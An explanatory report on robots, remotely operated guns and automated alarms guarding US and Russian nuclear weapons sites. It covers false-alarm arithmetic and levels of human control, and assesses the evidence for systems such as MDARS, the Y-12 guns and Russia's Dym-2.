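# Robots and autonomous systems in nuclear security: reliability and the risk of misjudgement

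## What is guarded, and how guard systems decide

Nuclear-armed states use robots, drones and automated sensors to guard their nuclear weapons and the plants that make them. Russia sends robots out with its mobile missile launchers, and a US missile base in Wyoming has machine guns that a guard fires from a central command post. Automation has a longer history elsewhere in nuclear forces. By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union saw a use for it in early warning and in nuclear command and control (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, 2020). Early warning systems are the satellites, radars and computers that report a missile attack. Command and control is the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons or hold them back.

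A guard robot is any ground vehicle, fixed gun mount or other machine that patrols, watches or defends a site. It may carry a weapon, and it works next to warheads whose theft, or apparent theft, a government would treat as an emergency. The worry is that its mistakes could mislead people who are trying to judge whether an attack has begun. How serious that risk is depends on what the machines guard and how they come to raise an alarm.

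### Silos, launchers, stores and plants

Missile fields are the hardest sites to guard because they are so large. The United States keeps its land-based long-range missiles in underground silos. *ICBM Modernization* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists 450 silos in five states, 400 of them with a missile inside. Nobody works at the silos. Guards live for days at a time in compounds that are each responsible for ten silos. The Montana wing's 150 silos are spread over 13,800 square miles, an area larger than Belgium, with an average of one silo per 92 square miles. The nearest compound is half an hour's drive from the base and the farthest is nearly three hours away, according to Brosam's *Security forces defend Airmen, nuclear assets*. The Wyoming wing's field covers 9,600 square miles, according to *Nuke Field Vigilance* (2012) in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

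Mobile launchers are heavy trucks that carry missiles along roads and through forest. Their safety depends on moving and hiding, so their guards have no permanent fence. Helicopters escort the convoys that carry American missiles between base and silo. Warhead stores and weapons plants are more compact, with layers of fencing and many guards close together, but some of what they hold is small enough to carry away.

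Guards must prevent sabotage as well as theft. A saboteur has to reach the target and damage it, but doesn't need to take anything out. Trevithick (2026), in *Security Forces Guarding ICBMs Need Fresh Tactics To Defend New Sentinel Silos*, points out that blowing up a missile in its silo would do serious harm even without a nuclear explosion. US guards train to retake a captured silo for a similar reason.

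Machines are attractive for guard duty because the work is long, routine and can be dangerous. Cole's *Missile Security* describes 12-hour shifts in Wyoming in 2025 and quotes an airman who spends a little more than half the year away from home. In Montana the days can run to 16 hours or more. Guards spend much of their time checking fences, lights, warning signs and weeds. Military planners call such jobs "dull, dirty and dangerous", and Boulanin and colleagues explain that autonomy appeals for these jobs because a machine does not get tired, bored, hungry or afraid. A sergeant in charge of the Wyoming machine guns told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system also keeps people out of danger.

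Site owners want technology that lets them employ fewer people, according to *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a study from Cornell University and Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. But the financial case is weaker than it looks, because more sensors usually mean more alarms, and somebody has to deal with them.

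### Detect, assess, delay, respond

Engineers call the combination of sensors, barriers, guards and procedures a physical protection system. The standard international account is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021). The handbook is non-binding guidance for nuclear material and facilities, but its logic also applies to missile fields.

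A sensor detects something, such as a body crossing a microwave beam or heat moving across an infrared detector's field of view. A person then assesses the alarm to find out what caused it. Barriers delay the intruder, and guards respond and try to stop the intruder before the theft or sabotage is complete. The IAEA counts detection as complete only after assessment, so the chance of detecting an intruder is the chance that the sensor reacts multiplied by the chance that the assessor judges the alarm correctly. If each of those is 90%, the chance of detection is 81%.

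Guards must arrive before an intruder gets past the doors and locks. Delay before the first alarm does not help them, because nobody yet knows there is an intruder. Suppose the doors and locks will hold an intruder for ten minutes after the first alarm, assessing the alarm takes one minute, and the guards then need eight minutes to arrive. They have a minute to spare. If the operator must first deal with two minutes' worth of other alarms, the guards arrive a minute too late, even though every sensor, lock and vehicle worked as designed.

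Machines have long done much of the detecting, and a patrol robot mainly adds a sensor that moves. The larger change is in assessment. *Remote video assessment for missile launch facilities* describes a 1995 Sandia project to send pictures from US missile silos to a security centre. The silos had alarms but no cameras, so guards had to drive to each alarm to learn its cause, and the pictures would save staff and journeys. With such a camera, a person still assesses the alarm, but from a desk. A program that labels the picture "deer" or "person" can replace that person, and if it automatically discards alarms it labels "deer", no guard will check whether it was right.

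Delay still comes mostly from concrete and steel, though a machine can raise a vehicle barrier. Response is the step where replacing a person means giving a machine a weapon.

### Who takes the decision

A gun mounted beside a gate is remotely operated if a guard aims and fires it through a camera and a screen. The Wyoming guns work this way, with a touchscreen and controller. If software picks out a target but the gun cannot fire until a guard approves, there is a human in the loop. If the gun will fire unless a guard stops it, the human is on the loop. The gun is fully autonomous if it selects targets and fires with nobody supervising.

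A single machine can operate at several of these levels at once, because its autonomy can differ from task to task. A robot may steer itself around a fence but leave every decision to shoot to a distant operator. The level can also change with a setting. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that Boulanin and colleagues describe, works under human control by design but includes a "fully autonomous" mode. An announcement that a state has bought an "autonomous guard robot" therefore gives very little information unless it specifies which tasks are autonomous. How useful a human on the loop is depends on how much time they have to intervene. A supervisor with three seconds to cancel a shot has little chance to look at anything except the machine's own display.

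Remote operation is vulnerable because it usually depends on a radio link, which an opponent can jam, intercept or fake. The IAEA advises against using wireless signals in systems that need the highest security, but a cable is impractical for a patrolling vehicle. If the vehicle's link fails, it must either stop, which leaves a gap in the guard, or carry on without its operator. Boulanin and colleagues list not needing a link that can be jammed among the military benefits of autonomy. This benefit gives an owner who began with firm human control a reason to loosen it later.

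Guard systems can use rule-based software or machine learning. Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote, such as "raise an alarm if both the microwave and the infrared sensor react". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, observe that such systems can be very dependable in predictable settings but often perform badly in situations their rules don't cover. Machine learning works from examples: engineers show a program many pictures of people and animals, and it adjusts itself until it sorts them well. It can handle far more variety than a list of rules can. However, engineers can see its inputs and outputs but find the computation between them hard to follow, and changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make it mislabel the object. Either kind of software can run at any level of human supervision. For example, a crude tripwire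 gun is fully autonomous, while a sophisticated learned detector may only advise a guard.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

A false alarm is an alarm with no real threat behind it. One with a known harmless cause, such as an animal or the wind, is a nuisance alarm. The IAEA uses "false alarm" only for alarms that the equipment itself generates, for instance through a failed component. Guards have to respond to both false and nuisance alarms. A missed detection is a real threat that raises no alarm, or one whose alarm somebody dismisses, as happened when protesters broke into the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee in 2012.

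The alarms at Minuteman missile silos were deliberately very sensitive, and squirrels, rabbits and even grasshoppers set them off, according to the National Park Service, which looks after a former missile site in South Dakota. In the 1960s, one team raced to a silo and found two camels, escaped from a nearby Passion play, rubbing against the fence. Another time, a local prankster threw a raccoon over the fence. An airman quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the US missile force, said, "We treat every alarm with the same seriousness." Air Force records show no potentially dangerous breach of a Minuteman silo.

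That attitude is hard to keep up, even with excellent equipment, when real intrusions are rare. Imagine a site that logs 1,000 sensor events a day. A classifier, a program that sorts events into "intruder" and "harmless", wrongly flags 0.1% of them, which makes one false alarm a day. A real intrusion happens once in ten years, and the classifier catches it 99% of the time. Over a decade, the site has about 3,650 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 real ones, so roughly one alarm in 3,700 is real. The classifier is 99.9% accurate on harmless events, but nearly all its alarms are false because the base rate of intrusions, meaning how often they occur, is so low.

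Operators can adjust the threshold, the degree of suspicion at which the classifier raises an alarm. The figures below for the loose and strict settings are invented, like the rest of the example, but the direction of the trade-off holds generally.

| Threshold | Harmless events flagged | False alarms in ten years | Chance of catching an intruder | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
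| Loose | 1% | about 36,500 | 99.9% | 0.003% |
| Middle | 0.1% | about 3,650 | 99% | 0.03% |
| Strict | 0.01% | about 365 | 90% | 0.25% |

The strict setting cuts the guards' trips by 90%, but it misses one intruder in ten instead of one in a hundred, and 99.75% of its alarms are still false. The IAEA suggests removing the causes of false alarms, which is why the Montana guards inspect the vegetation around silos, or pairing two different sensors so that an alarm sounds only when both react. With paired sensors, however, an intruder who evades either one raises no alarm.

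At the rate in the table's middle row, a guard would respond to one false alarm a day, and someone who serves four years would probably never see a real one. That is tiresome but tolerable, and it may be worthwhile if the guard is there for the one alarm that matters. The same rate would be disastrous for a machine allowed to fire, which would shoot at animals, blown rubbish, ranchers or maintenance crews some 3,650 times for every shot at an intruder. For even half its shots to be at intruders, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one harmless event in 3.7 million while still catching 99% of intruders.

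Having a person check each alarm greatly reduces the number of false ones. Suppose that a guard at a screen rejects 99% of the false alarms and confirms 99% of the real ones. Over ten years, the guard would confirm about 37 false alarms and 0.98 real ones, so one confirmed alarm in 38 would be real. This is a hundredfold improvement, but still a poor basis for shooting without a closer look. The calculation also assumes that the guard judges the picture independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, weakens that assumption. Horowitz and colleagues fear that people could defer to the system instead of using their own judgement in a crisis, when a second opinion would matter most.

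Long runs of false alarms instead make people trust alarms less. Bandlow and colleagues review experiments in which operators responded late, switched alarms off, or responded only about as often as they believed alarms to be true. In the example, operators who did the last of these would ignore nearly every alarm. Bandlow and colleagues then model a site with 272 sensors, where operators need 45 seconds to assess an alarm. At the most sensitive setting, which produces 2,720 alarms a day, a lone operator can never clear the queue and the chance of interrupting an intruder falls to zero. Two operators also do much worse once the model includes slower responses from lost trust, but three can cope. The inputs are notional because the researchers had no performance data from real alarm stations, so the results can't be used to estimate the odds at any actual site. But the mechanism is convincing,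 and it implies that a more sensitive sensor can make a site with few staff less secure.

Two simplifications in this arithmetic make the machine look more reliable than it is. First, it assumes a fixed detection rate, which the IAEA warns no sensor has; performance changes with weather, age and the skill of the intruder, who can choose a stormy night. Second, both the worked example and the queueing model treat alarms as unrelated, but a flaw in software shared by 150 silos could set off alarms at all of them within a minute. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many units fail in the same way. To the person at the console, it would look much more like an attack than an alarm set off by a stray camel does.

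### Security, reconnaissance and launch

The consequences of an error depend on the job. In security, which means guarding weapons and sites, a false alarm sends guards on an unnecessary trip and slightly reduces their trust in the system, while a missed detection could lead to the loss of a missile or warhead. An armed machine can also kill an innocent person. These losses are grave, but they happen at a known place where people can go and look.

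States use satellites, aircraft, drones or underwater vehicles for reconnaissance of other states' nuclear forces. Boulanin and colleagues expect machine learning to help armed forces search the resulting data for signs that an opponent is preparing a nuclear attack. A missed detection leaves a state unprepared, and a state that mistakes an exercise for a mobilisation may put its own forces on alert. Horowitz and colleagues would call the result inadvertent escalation if that deliberate step crossed a limit that the state did not know its opponent had. They distinguish it from accidental escalation, in which nobody meant to take the step, as when a weapon malfunctions.

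Launch-related machines warn of missile attack, carry orders or deliver warheads. Leaders may have only minutes to act on what these systems report, and cannot send anyone to check. A false alarm could start a nuclear war. A missed attack could deprive a state of its second strike, which is retaliation by the forces that survive an attack, so planners cannot simply choose a strict threshold for warnings. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, finds that US doctrine for warning of missile attack within a region accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert those in danger. Real attacks are also rarer than intrusions at a guarded fence; no state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false.

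A security alarm can also affect judgements about whether an attack has begun. On an ordinary night, a report of intruders at a missile base would lead to a routine check. In a crisis, an officer might expect sabotage just before a larger attack, and could take the same report as evidence that the attack had started.

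## Patrol robots at the Nevada nuclear site and later US guard systems

The Mobile Detection Assessment Response System, or MDARS, is a diesel-powered patrol vehicle about the size of a golf cart. In 2010 it began guarding part of the Nevada National Security Site, the desert range where the United States used to test nuclear weapons. It was unarmed, and a guard at a screen assessed whatever it found. Engineers and auditors wrote an unusual amount about its development, but no public test results seem to show how reliably the Nevada model told intruders from animals.

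### From army warehouses to the desert

The US Army and Navy started the programme in the late 1980s because the guard force at military warehouses was shrinking. The first robot was designed for indoor use and was meant to look for intruders, fires and floods, and to check the stock by reading radio tags. In 1993 the Army hired the company that later became General Dynamics Robotic Systems to develop an outdoor version for storage yards, docks and airfields, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Concerning the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System Program* (2006). In 1996 the company demonstrated a vehicle that steered itself, and in 1997 it demonstrated one that avoided collisions.

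The indoor robot never reached production. Its wheeled base came from Cybermotion, a small firm that stopped operating in 2003 and left the Army without a supplier. Someone complained to a congressman that the programme was a waste of money, and the congressman asked for an audit. The auditors partly agreed with the complaint. They found no sign that anybody had meant the programme to fail, but they criticised the Army for having no fallback when it knew the supplier was financially weak. They also objected that General Dynamics had run most of the tests itself and blamed its supplier for the failures. The Army rejected these conclusions, saying the government had approved the company's tests in advance. It ended the indoor programme anyway and continued with the outdoor one.

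Civilian guards at Hawthorne Army Depot in Nevada had the outdoor robot from 2004. Defense Update's *Robotic Security Vehicles at AUVSI 2007* reported a forecast that six US depots would have it by 2010. The Nevada nuclear site belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains US warheads. NNSA and a DOE security office bought one robot for the site in 2009 and two more from the Army in 2010.

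On 4 October 2010, NNSA's *New Robots Improve Security While Reducing Costs* announced that the first of the three robots was working and that the other two would follow within six months. The first had started on 30 September, according to the DOE Office of Health, Safety and Security's *HSS Helps Pioneer "Robot" Patrol Technology*.

### How it patrols, and when a guard takes over

The robot drives routes that people set in advance, but it runs them at random, which makes its movements harder to predict. It steers around obstacles by itself. NNSA says it can reach 20 miles per hour and run for more than half a day without refuelling.

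*Radar-Based Intruder Detection for a Robotic Security System* (Cory, Everett and Pastore) gives the fullest account of how the outdoor robot finds people, though it describes a prototype from about 1998. The prototype stops at randomly chosen places, because its motion sensors only work while it stands still. A turret then turns in steps so that a thermal camera can check one wedge of the scene at a time for movement. If something moves, the turret centres on it and a radar measures its distance and speed.

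The radar uses the Doppler effect, which changes the frequency of an echo from a moving object. The change equals twice the radar's frequency times the object's speed, divided by the speed of light. At the prototype's 77 gigahertz, a person walking towards the robot at five feet per second shifts the echo by about 780 hertz. Software combines the distance with the size of the shape in the camera picture to estimate the object's actual size, then labels the object human or non-human.

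The Nevada model also had a laser scanner with 16 lasers on a spinning head. SecurityInfoWatch's *Government introduces surveillance robots* (2010) lists a radar, an infrared camera, a spotlight and a microphone as well.

Radio tags let the robot check on stored items, gates and locks as it passes. Each tag identifies itself when it receives a radio signal from the robot. *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*, by Laird, Everett and colleagues, reports that the Navy tried this with the indoor robot at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama in 1998. In the hardest test, the robot read 50 of 52 tags hidden among stacked crates of rifles. Its estimates of where 117 tags were had an average error of about 15 feet, which is accurate enough to detect that a crate has left the building, but not that somebody has moved it across the aisle.

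According to NNSA, the robot "operates independently" and needs direct action from the operator only to assess a situation it has come across. The guard then looks at live video and can speak to whoever is there through a loudspeaker or drive the robot manually. Guards can also start or postpone a patrol. In the IAEA handbook's terms, the robot does the detection and a person does the assessment.

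Software still influences what the operator sees. Laird and colleagues describe a control system that could run up to 32 robots with very little supervision. If several robots raise alarms at once, the program ranks the alarms and sends them to the operator in that order. On the outdoor prototype, each alarm also came with a percentage showing how certain the system was. A busy guard would have good reason to rely on the ranking and the percentage, which is how automation bias usually arises. Nevada had only three robots, so queues there were probably short.

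### What the robots guarded, and what they saved

Some press reports placed the robots much closer to nuclear weapons than the evidence supports. Gizmodo introduced them as monitoring "America's nuclear stockpiles", but NNSA said only that they would patrol "remote portions" of the site. Beidel's *Robots become nuclear site's junkyard dogs*, the most specific account, reports that the first robot watched 25 acres of underground pits containing classified government materials, but does not say what the materials were. The pits were holes in the ground, not the plutonium warhead cores that are also called "pits".

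However, *NTS Security Upgrades in Full Swing*, an NNSA article from before the robots arrived, lists MDARS in a five-year plan of new equipment for the Device Assembly Facility, a high-security complex on the same site that had recently taken on new work with nuclear materials. NNSA may therefore have meant the robots to work near such materials at some stage. The 2010 announcements do not place them there, and none of these accounts describes them guarding finished warheads.

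NNSA estimated that using the robots instead of building a fixed system would avoid $6 million of spending on cameras, towers, lights, motion detectors and buried cables. It expected to avoid another $1 million a year in guard costs and equipment maintenance. Route Fifty's *Robots guard nuclear test site* reports both figures as savings per robot, which would triple the totals, but NNSA's release does not.

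Neither figure is a net saving, because NNSA did not publish what it paid for the robots. The Defense Department had also paid to develop them. Its Office of Inspector General found that the Army had requested $14.4 million for one phase of the outdoor robot's development between 2004 and 2006, and that the programme office could not produce complete costs. The robots may still have been good value for NNSA, which had a large desert to watch and could buy a finished design. But the savings estimate came from NNSA itself, within days of the first robot starting work, and a later audit would be needed to confirm it.

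### How often it was wrong

According to Cory and colleagues, the Army and Navy required the outdoor robot to detect at least 95% of moving intruders at the most secure sites, at any distance from 2 to 100 metres, even in near darkness. Each robot could raise no more than one false or nuisance alarm per shift. Three robots working one shift a day could therefore produce almost 1,100 such alarms a year and still meet this limit.

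Cory and colleagues report that the prototype did much better than this, with detection above 99%, false alarms below 1% and, in early tests, almost no nuisance alarms. These figures deserve little weight. The three authors worked for the manufacturer and for the Navy centre that directed the project, and although an Army test centre took part in the trials, the paper doesn't say how many there were. It also doesn't say what the 1% is a percentage of, so readers can't work out how many false alarms a guard would face.

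The prototype also had weaknesses that a high detection rate would not show. Its sensors detected motion, so they might miss a person who lay still while the turret swept past. They also worked only when the robot had stopped, so it could drive past an intruder between stops.

One recorded mistake by the Nevada robot dates from its first month. Stephen Scott, a security engineer at the site, told a local television station that a herd of antelope had wandered in during a weekend shift. The robot "saw them as a human type", drove up and challenged them, SecurityInfoWatch reported. The prototype's rules may explain how this could happen. The prototype compared an object's size with an area of 32 square feet, large enough for a person with arms and legs stretched out, and an antelope fits within that area. However, the Nevada model had different sensors and may have distinguished people from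 animals in another way.

The error led only to a short drive, but Scott's wording suggests that the robot approached the animals before any guard had identified them. This is harmless when the robot has only a loudspeaker. Beidel and SecurityInfoWatch note that the military could fit the same vehicle with weapons. The DOE Office of Health, Safety and Security had to deny a humour website's story that the Nevada robots carried live missiles.

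A more worrying fault had appeared earlier, in the indoor robot at Anniston. It worked well for several months and then began to report intruders "with a high degree of certainty" when nobody was there. Laird and colleagues found that dust from worn electrical contacts in the spinning sensor head was causing short circuits on the board below. The software calculated the certainty score from the same bad signals, so a guard who checked only high-scoring alarms would still have responded to these false ones. The engineers fixed the fault with an insulating coating, but robots of the same design and age would tend to wear in the same way, so a fleet could develop it at about the same time.

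The robot at Anniston also depended heavily on tidy surroundings. It lost its way when workers left some crates up to a foot out of line, and again when a forklift knocked a pillar five inches sideways. The guards had received about two hours of training, which Laird and colleagues admit was far too little. Until the engineers added the neighbouring buildings to the map on the screen, some guards did not know where the robot's building stood, which is a serious handicap when sending people to an alarm.

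No measured error rate for the Nevada model appears to be public. The Inspector General's report lists nine tests of the indoor system between 1995 and 2002 and records problems with things such as navigation, battery charging and obstacles, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The Army told the auditors that independent government testers would examine the outdoor robot before production, so official files may contain better figures.

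It is also unclear what became of the Nevada fleet. The 2010 announcements describe only the first robot at work. *American nuclear materials storage site guarded by robots* (Tobe, 2014) reported several still on duty in March 2014. A month earlier, US Marines had used an MDARS vehicle in an exercise to defend an airfield in California, according to *SPAWAR system provides security for Marines* (Wu, 2014). Ageing software may have been a problem by then. Beidel describes four onboard computers running Windows XP, and Microsoft ended routine security updates for XP in April 2014. This is not evidence that NNSA retired the robots.

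### Guns fired from a control room

US weapons plants also have remotely operated guns on motorised mounts, like the ones in Wyoming. These are under tighter human control than the patrol robots. The first in the nuclear weapons complex went to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites*. Sandia adapted a commercial design from Precision Remotes, a Californian company. Guards work the guns with a joystick from up to a mile away, according to American City & County's *Remote Weapons System Deployed At Oak Ridge Nuclear Plant*, though the article wrongly describes Y-12 as a power station.

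Neither account gives a date or the number of guns. The Nevada site's 2005–2010 upgrade plan included towers with remotely operated automatic weapons, so the Y-12 guns probably date from the same decade. The article on that plan says that some of the new equipment was in use and some was still to come, but it doesn't specify whether the towers were in use.

Sandia argues that the guns lead to better decisions because a guard who is not under fire feels less stress. That is plausible, but the guard also sees less, since everything comes through cameras and sensors. Sandia tested the guns against mock attackers and ran computer simulations. In many of the simulations, the guns improved accuracy and delayed intruders for longer. These results concern stopping attackers, and Sandia reports nothing on how often an operator would target the wrong person.

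Operating a gun at Y-12 requires two people. The Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008) sets the general rules for such weapons. Its central rule is that a gun must not fire "except upon command of a human operator". The operator must give three separate commands, to enable the gun, arm it and fire it, and at least one of them must close its own physical circuit. If power or communications fail, the gun goes into a safe state and stays there when they return. The drawback is that an attacker can disable the gun by cutting the communications link.

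The standard puts the chance of all three commands failing together at less than one in a million. This holds if, for example, each command fails less than one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, since 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 is one in a million. A shared fault would invalidate this calculation, so the standard requires separate signals to prevent any single fault from imitating two of the three commands.

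These safeguards protect against accidental firing, but they do very little to stop an operator who mistakes a maintenance worker for an intruder, because that operator will give all three commands on purpose.

Sensors can also influence the choice of target. The standard allows a sensor to swing a gun towards something without the operator's approval, provided that the safety catches are on while the gun moves. A person must still decide individually whether to fire on each target. But the camera and gun may already be pointing at whatever the sensor picked out when the operator starts to consider whether it is harmless.

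The standard is voluntary unless a contract or another official document makes it binding. It recommends that Department of Energy (DOE) sites include it in their purchase orders, but the number that did so is not public. DOE has since proposed a revision. According to a notice on RevCom, the department's system for reviewing standards, the new version would reflect changes in technology and set out what DOE expects of sites that obtain and use these weapons.

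Air Force staff helped write the 2008 standard. But the guns at the Wyoming missile base, which were in service by 2012, belong to the Pentagon, which has its own directive on autonomous weapons.

Public evidence on newer machines is weaker still. None of these government documents shows a four-legged robot or a patrol drone guarding US warheads, weapons plants or missile silos. Some sites may still use them, since most of the documents are more than ten years old and sites have good reason not to publish how they are guarded. A more recent NNSA item, dated March 2026 on the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Facility Security & Safety* page, is about counter-drone systems, which protect sites from other people's drones.

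## Armed guard robots and drones at Russian missile bases

American nuclear sites use different machines for patrolling and shooting. The Nevada robot moved around but had no weapon, and the guns at Y-12 and in Wyoming stay on their mounts. In March 2014 Russia announced a vehicle that would both patrol and shoot at its nuclear missile bases. More than twelve years later, there is no good public evidence that it ever entered service. The bases do seem to have a gun that rises out of a concrete housing near the silo, a crewed armoured vehicle that reporters often mistook for a robot, and small reconnaissance drones.

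### The robot planned for 2014

Russia's Strategic Missile Forces operate the country's land-based nuclear missiles. On 12 March 2014 their spokesman, Major Dmitry Andreyev, said the forces had begun testing mobile robots that month. The Defence Ministry planned to put the robots at five launch sites during 2014, according to Sputnik's *Russian Military to Deploy Security Bots at Missile Bases* (2014). The robots would scout, patrol, destroy still or moving targets and support human guards with gunfire. The state news agency TASS reported that they had optical and radar sensors, and could aim, track and hit targets "in automatic and semi-automatic control modes".

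Russian television showed the robot in April. Army Recognition's *Russian army to use unmanned ground robot Taifun-M to protect Yars* (2014) took the name Taifun-M from the broadcast and reported that the robot would guard bases with Yars and Topol-M intercontinental missiles. An operator would control it over a secure wireless link, and artificial intelligence would follow "in the future". The Moscow Times later repeated the published figures: a weight of 900 kilograms, a 12.7 mm machine gun, a top speed of 45 kilometres per hour, ten hours of activity and up to a week on standby.

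By August the target date had slipped by six years, and Andreyev expected the forces to deploy the robots by 2020. He called the machine a "remote-controlled firing system" and said that a military academy would start training its operators in 2015.

The name Taifun-M was almost certainly a mistake. Two days after giving the new date, Andreyev described the Taifun-M, or Typhoon-M, as an armoured vehicle that carries a drone, according to Army Recognition's *New Typhoon-M 8x8 combat anti-sabotage vehicle will protect Russian ballistic missiles Yars* (2014). The vehicle has eight wheels, the hull of a troop carrier and, according to StrategyPage (2021), a crew of four.

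The robot on television was more likely the Volk-2 ("Wolf-2"), a tracked vehicle from a radio factory in Izhevsk. Army Guide's *MRK-002-BG-57 Volk-2* links it to Andreyev's March announcement and gives the same ten hours and one week of endurance. However, it lists a higher weight, 1,100 kilograms, and a lower speed, 35 kilometres per hour. The Volk-2 can carry a 12.7 mm or 7.62 mm machine gun or a 30 mm grenade launcher. It has a thermal imager and a laser rangefinder, and buyers can add a ground radar. An operator controls it by radio from up to five kilometres away, but it can also follow a set route and steer around obstacles by itself, much as the Nevada robot did.

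The mix-up over names persisted into 2016. Space Daily's *Fifty Drones Guarding Russian Nuclear Missile Assets* (February 2016) reported that a "mobile security robot called Taifun-M" had protected Russian missile sites since 2013. Deliveries of the crewed vehicle began that year, so the report probably described an armoured car with four people inside as an armed robot.

### Two years of trials

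Andreyev had expected testing to end in 2014, but The Moscow Times' *Russian Battle Robots Near Testing for Military Use* (2015) reported that the forces were still preparing for trials of mobile and fixed robots in the Astrakhan region in January 2015. A year later, the commander of the missile forces, General Sergei Karakayev, said that a regiment had begun testing an "automated security system armed with an auto-cannon". Sputnik's *Flawless Guard* (2016) took this to be the mobile robot, although the general's description could equally apply to a fixed gun.

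In March 2016 the ministry announced that a mobile robot would take part in an exercise with truck-mounted Topol missiles near Irkutsk, in Siberia. TASS's *Russia's strategic missile force to test mobile robot at forthcoming exercise* (2016) reported that the exercise would involve about 4,000 troops and that one aim was to test how well the robot's weapon mount could track drones. The ministry did not give the robot's name, weight or endurance. The Diplomat's *Russia to Test New Mobile Robot at Upcoming Strategic Missile Force Drill* described it as probably a variant of Platform-M, a small remotely operated machine with a Kalashnikov rifle and four grenade launchers. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the US Army, lists a 7.62 mm machine gun instead of the rifle.

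Platform-M's part in the exercise is only a guess, though many later accounts treat it as fact. The ministry's description of the unnamed robot closely matches the manufacturer's description of Platform-M, but it matches the ministry's March 2014 announcement just as closely, and that announcement was probably about the Volk-2.

In October 2016 the missile forces' head of combat training, Evgeny Shchelkanov, told the Interfax agency that they had finished testing a robot that looked like "a small tractor", with machine guns and an automatic grenade launcher. The Moscow Times' *Russian Rocket Troops Get Heavily Armed Robot* (2016) reported that the forces had acquired the robot, though Shchelkanov had not said this. The ministry was more cautious in a statement the next month. According to Oblastnaya Gazeta's *Российские ракеты будут защищать при помощи боевых роботов* (2016), researchers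 had worked out how the forces might use a mobile robot, which could one day guard mobile launchers. In the meantime, those units would receive the crewed Taifun-M.

The mobile robot then largely disappears from official accounts. The Russian Defence Ministry's *Доля современных образцов вооружения подразделений охраны и разведки РВСН в 2021 году* (2021) describes new equipment for the guard units, covering the Taifun-M and its drone but no ground robot. The ministry had eagerly publicised the trials, so it would have had little reason to hide a success, though the forces may have kept a few robots without announcing it.

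### The gun beside the silo

The fixed gun got further, and in November 2016 the ministry said it had passed military trials at Kozelsk, a missile base in the Kaluga region south-west of Moscow. Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016) describes a remotely operated mount with cameras and radar, ready to fire in under 30 seconds at targets up to 400 metres away. The ministry did not publish its weight or battery life, but these matter much less than they do for a vehicle because the gun sits in concrete beside the silo.

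The system's designer, Dmitry Perminov, claimed that its radar could detect a person about four and a half miles away. The system can therefore watch a far larger area than its gun can defend. The War Zone's *Russia's Unmanned Missile Silo Sentry Is Right out of the Game "Contra"* explains that the radar is meant to detect something first, then the cameras turn towards it, and a person identifies it before deciding whether to shoot. During testing, according to Perminov, the system filmed a man sawing through an electric cable, and a team went out and caught him without needing the gun.

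In August 2020 Karakayev said that the Kozelsk division was the first to receive a new generation of protection systems, including robotic guns. State television broadcast pictures of one in February 2021. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Боевого робота РВСН впервые показали на видео* (2021) calls the gun Dym-2 ("Smoke-2") and gives the fullest account of how a site uses it. More than a hundred ordinary and thermal cameras cover the approaches. Guards at screens warn an intruder over a loudspeaker, who is then supposed to stand still until a patrol arrives. If the intruder does anything else, an operator can open the armoured lid of a concrete cylinder two metres high, and a mount with machine guns, grenade launchers and smoke charges rises out of it.

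This is the best evidence that any armed robot guards Russian nuclear missiles, but it all comes from the Russian state. The missile forces' press office provided the details, and a military television channel provided the pictures. The newspaper presented the footage as the first ever, although Sputnik's *Russian MoD Releases Video of Guard Robot Test With Grenade Launcher* (2016) had reported on a ministry video of a pop-up gun at Kozelsk more than four years earlier.

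In June 2026, the Russian war correspondent Alexander Rogatkin posted a video of a Dym-2 that looks like a different weapon. It was the third showing of the Dym-2 to be described as the first. Lenta.ru's *Журналист рассказал о «свинцовом облаке» для защиты ядерных ракет* (2026) describes eight blocks of ten small-calibre barrels that fire ten rounds at a time. www1.ru's *80-barrel machine gun complex for RSF positions protection shown* (2026) gives a range of 150 metres and a 240-degree arc of fire, whereas the earlier gun could reach 400 metres and turn in a full circle. Two weapons may share the name, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. The 2026 version carries only 80 rounds, enough for eight bursts.

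As in Wyoming, the case for such guns is that they can watch scattered silos constantly while exposing fewer guards to danger. The War Zone is sceptical of the Russian gun but says similar weapons could be useful at American silos.

The War Zone's main concern was that one person can monitor several guns but fire only one at a time, so an attack on several silos at once could leave most of the guns idle. By 2026 one operator could control up to 16 guns, which looked demanding. The War Zone also objected that a radar on the gun mount cannot scan while the mount is under its closed lid. The cameras at Kozelsk seem to solve that problem because they are outside the gun.

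The trials don't establish how often the system makes mistakes. The ministry said that soldiers playing saboteurs had failed to get in unnoticed, but it didn't say how many tried, how often the sensors raised false alarms, or whether anyone tested the system on harmless people. The loudspeaker procedure works only if the intruder hears the warning, understands it and stays calm. A lost mushroom picker who panics and runs will look like a saboteur ignoring an order, though an operator may be able to tell the difference, especially if a patrol is already close.

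### What "automatic and semi-automatic" means

The ministry's phrase about automatic modes is weak evidence that these robots choose whom to shoot, though it has encouraged that belief. Nearly the same words appear in descriptions of the Volk-2, the Platform-M and the unnamed robot of 2016, which suggests stock wording from a specification or sales brochure.

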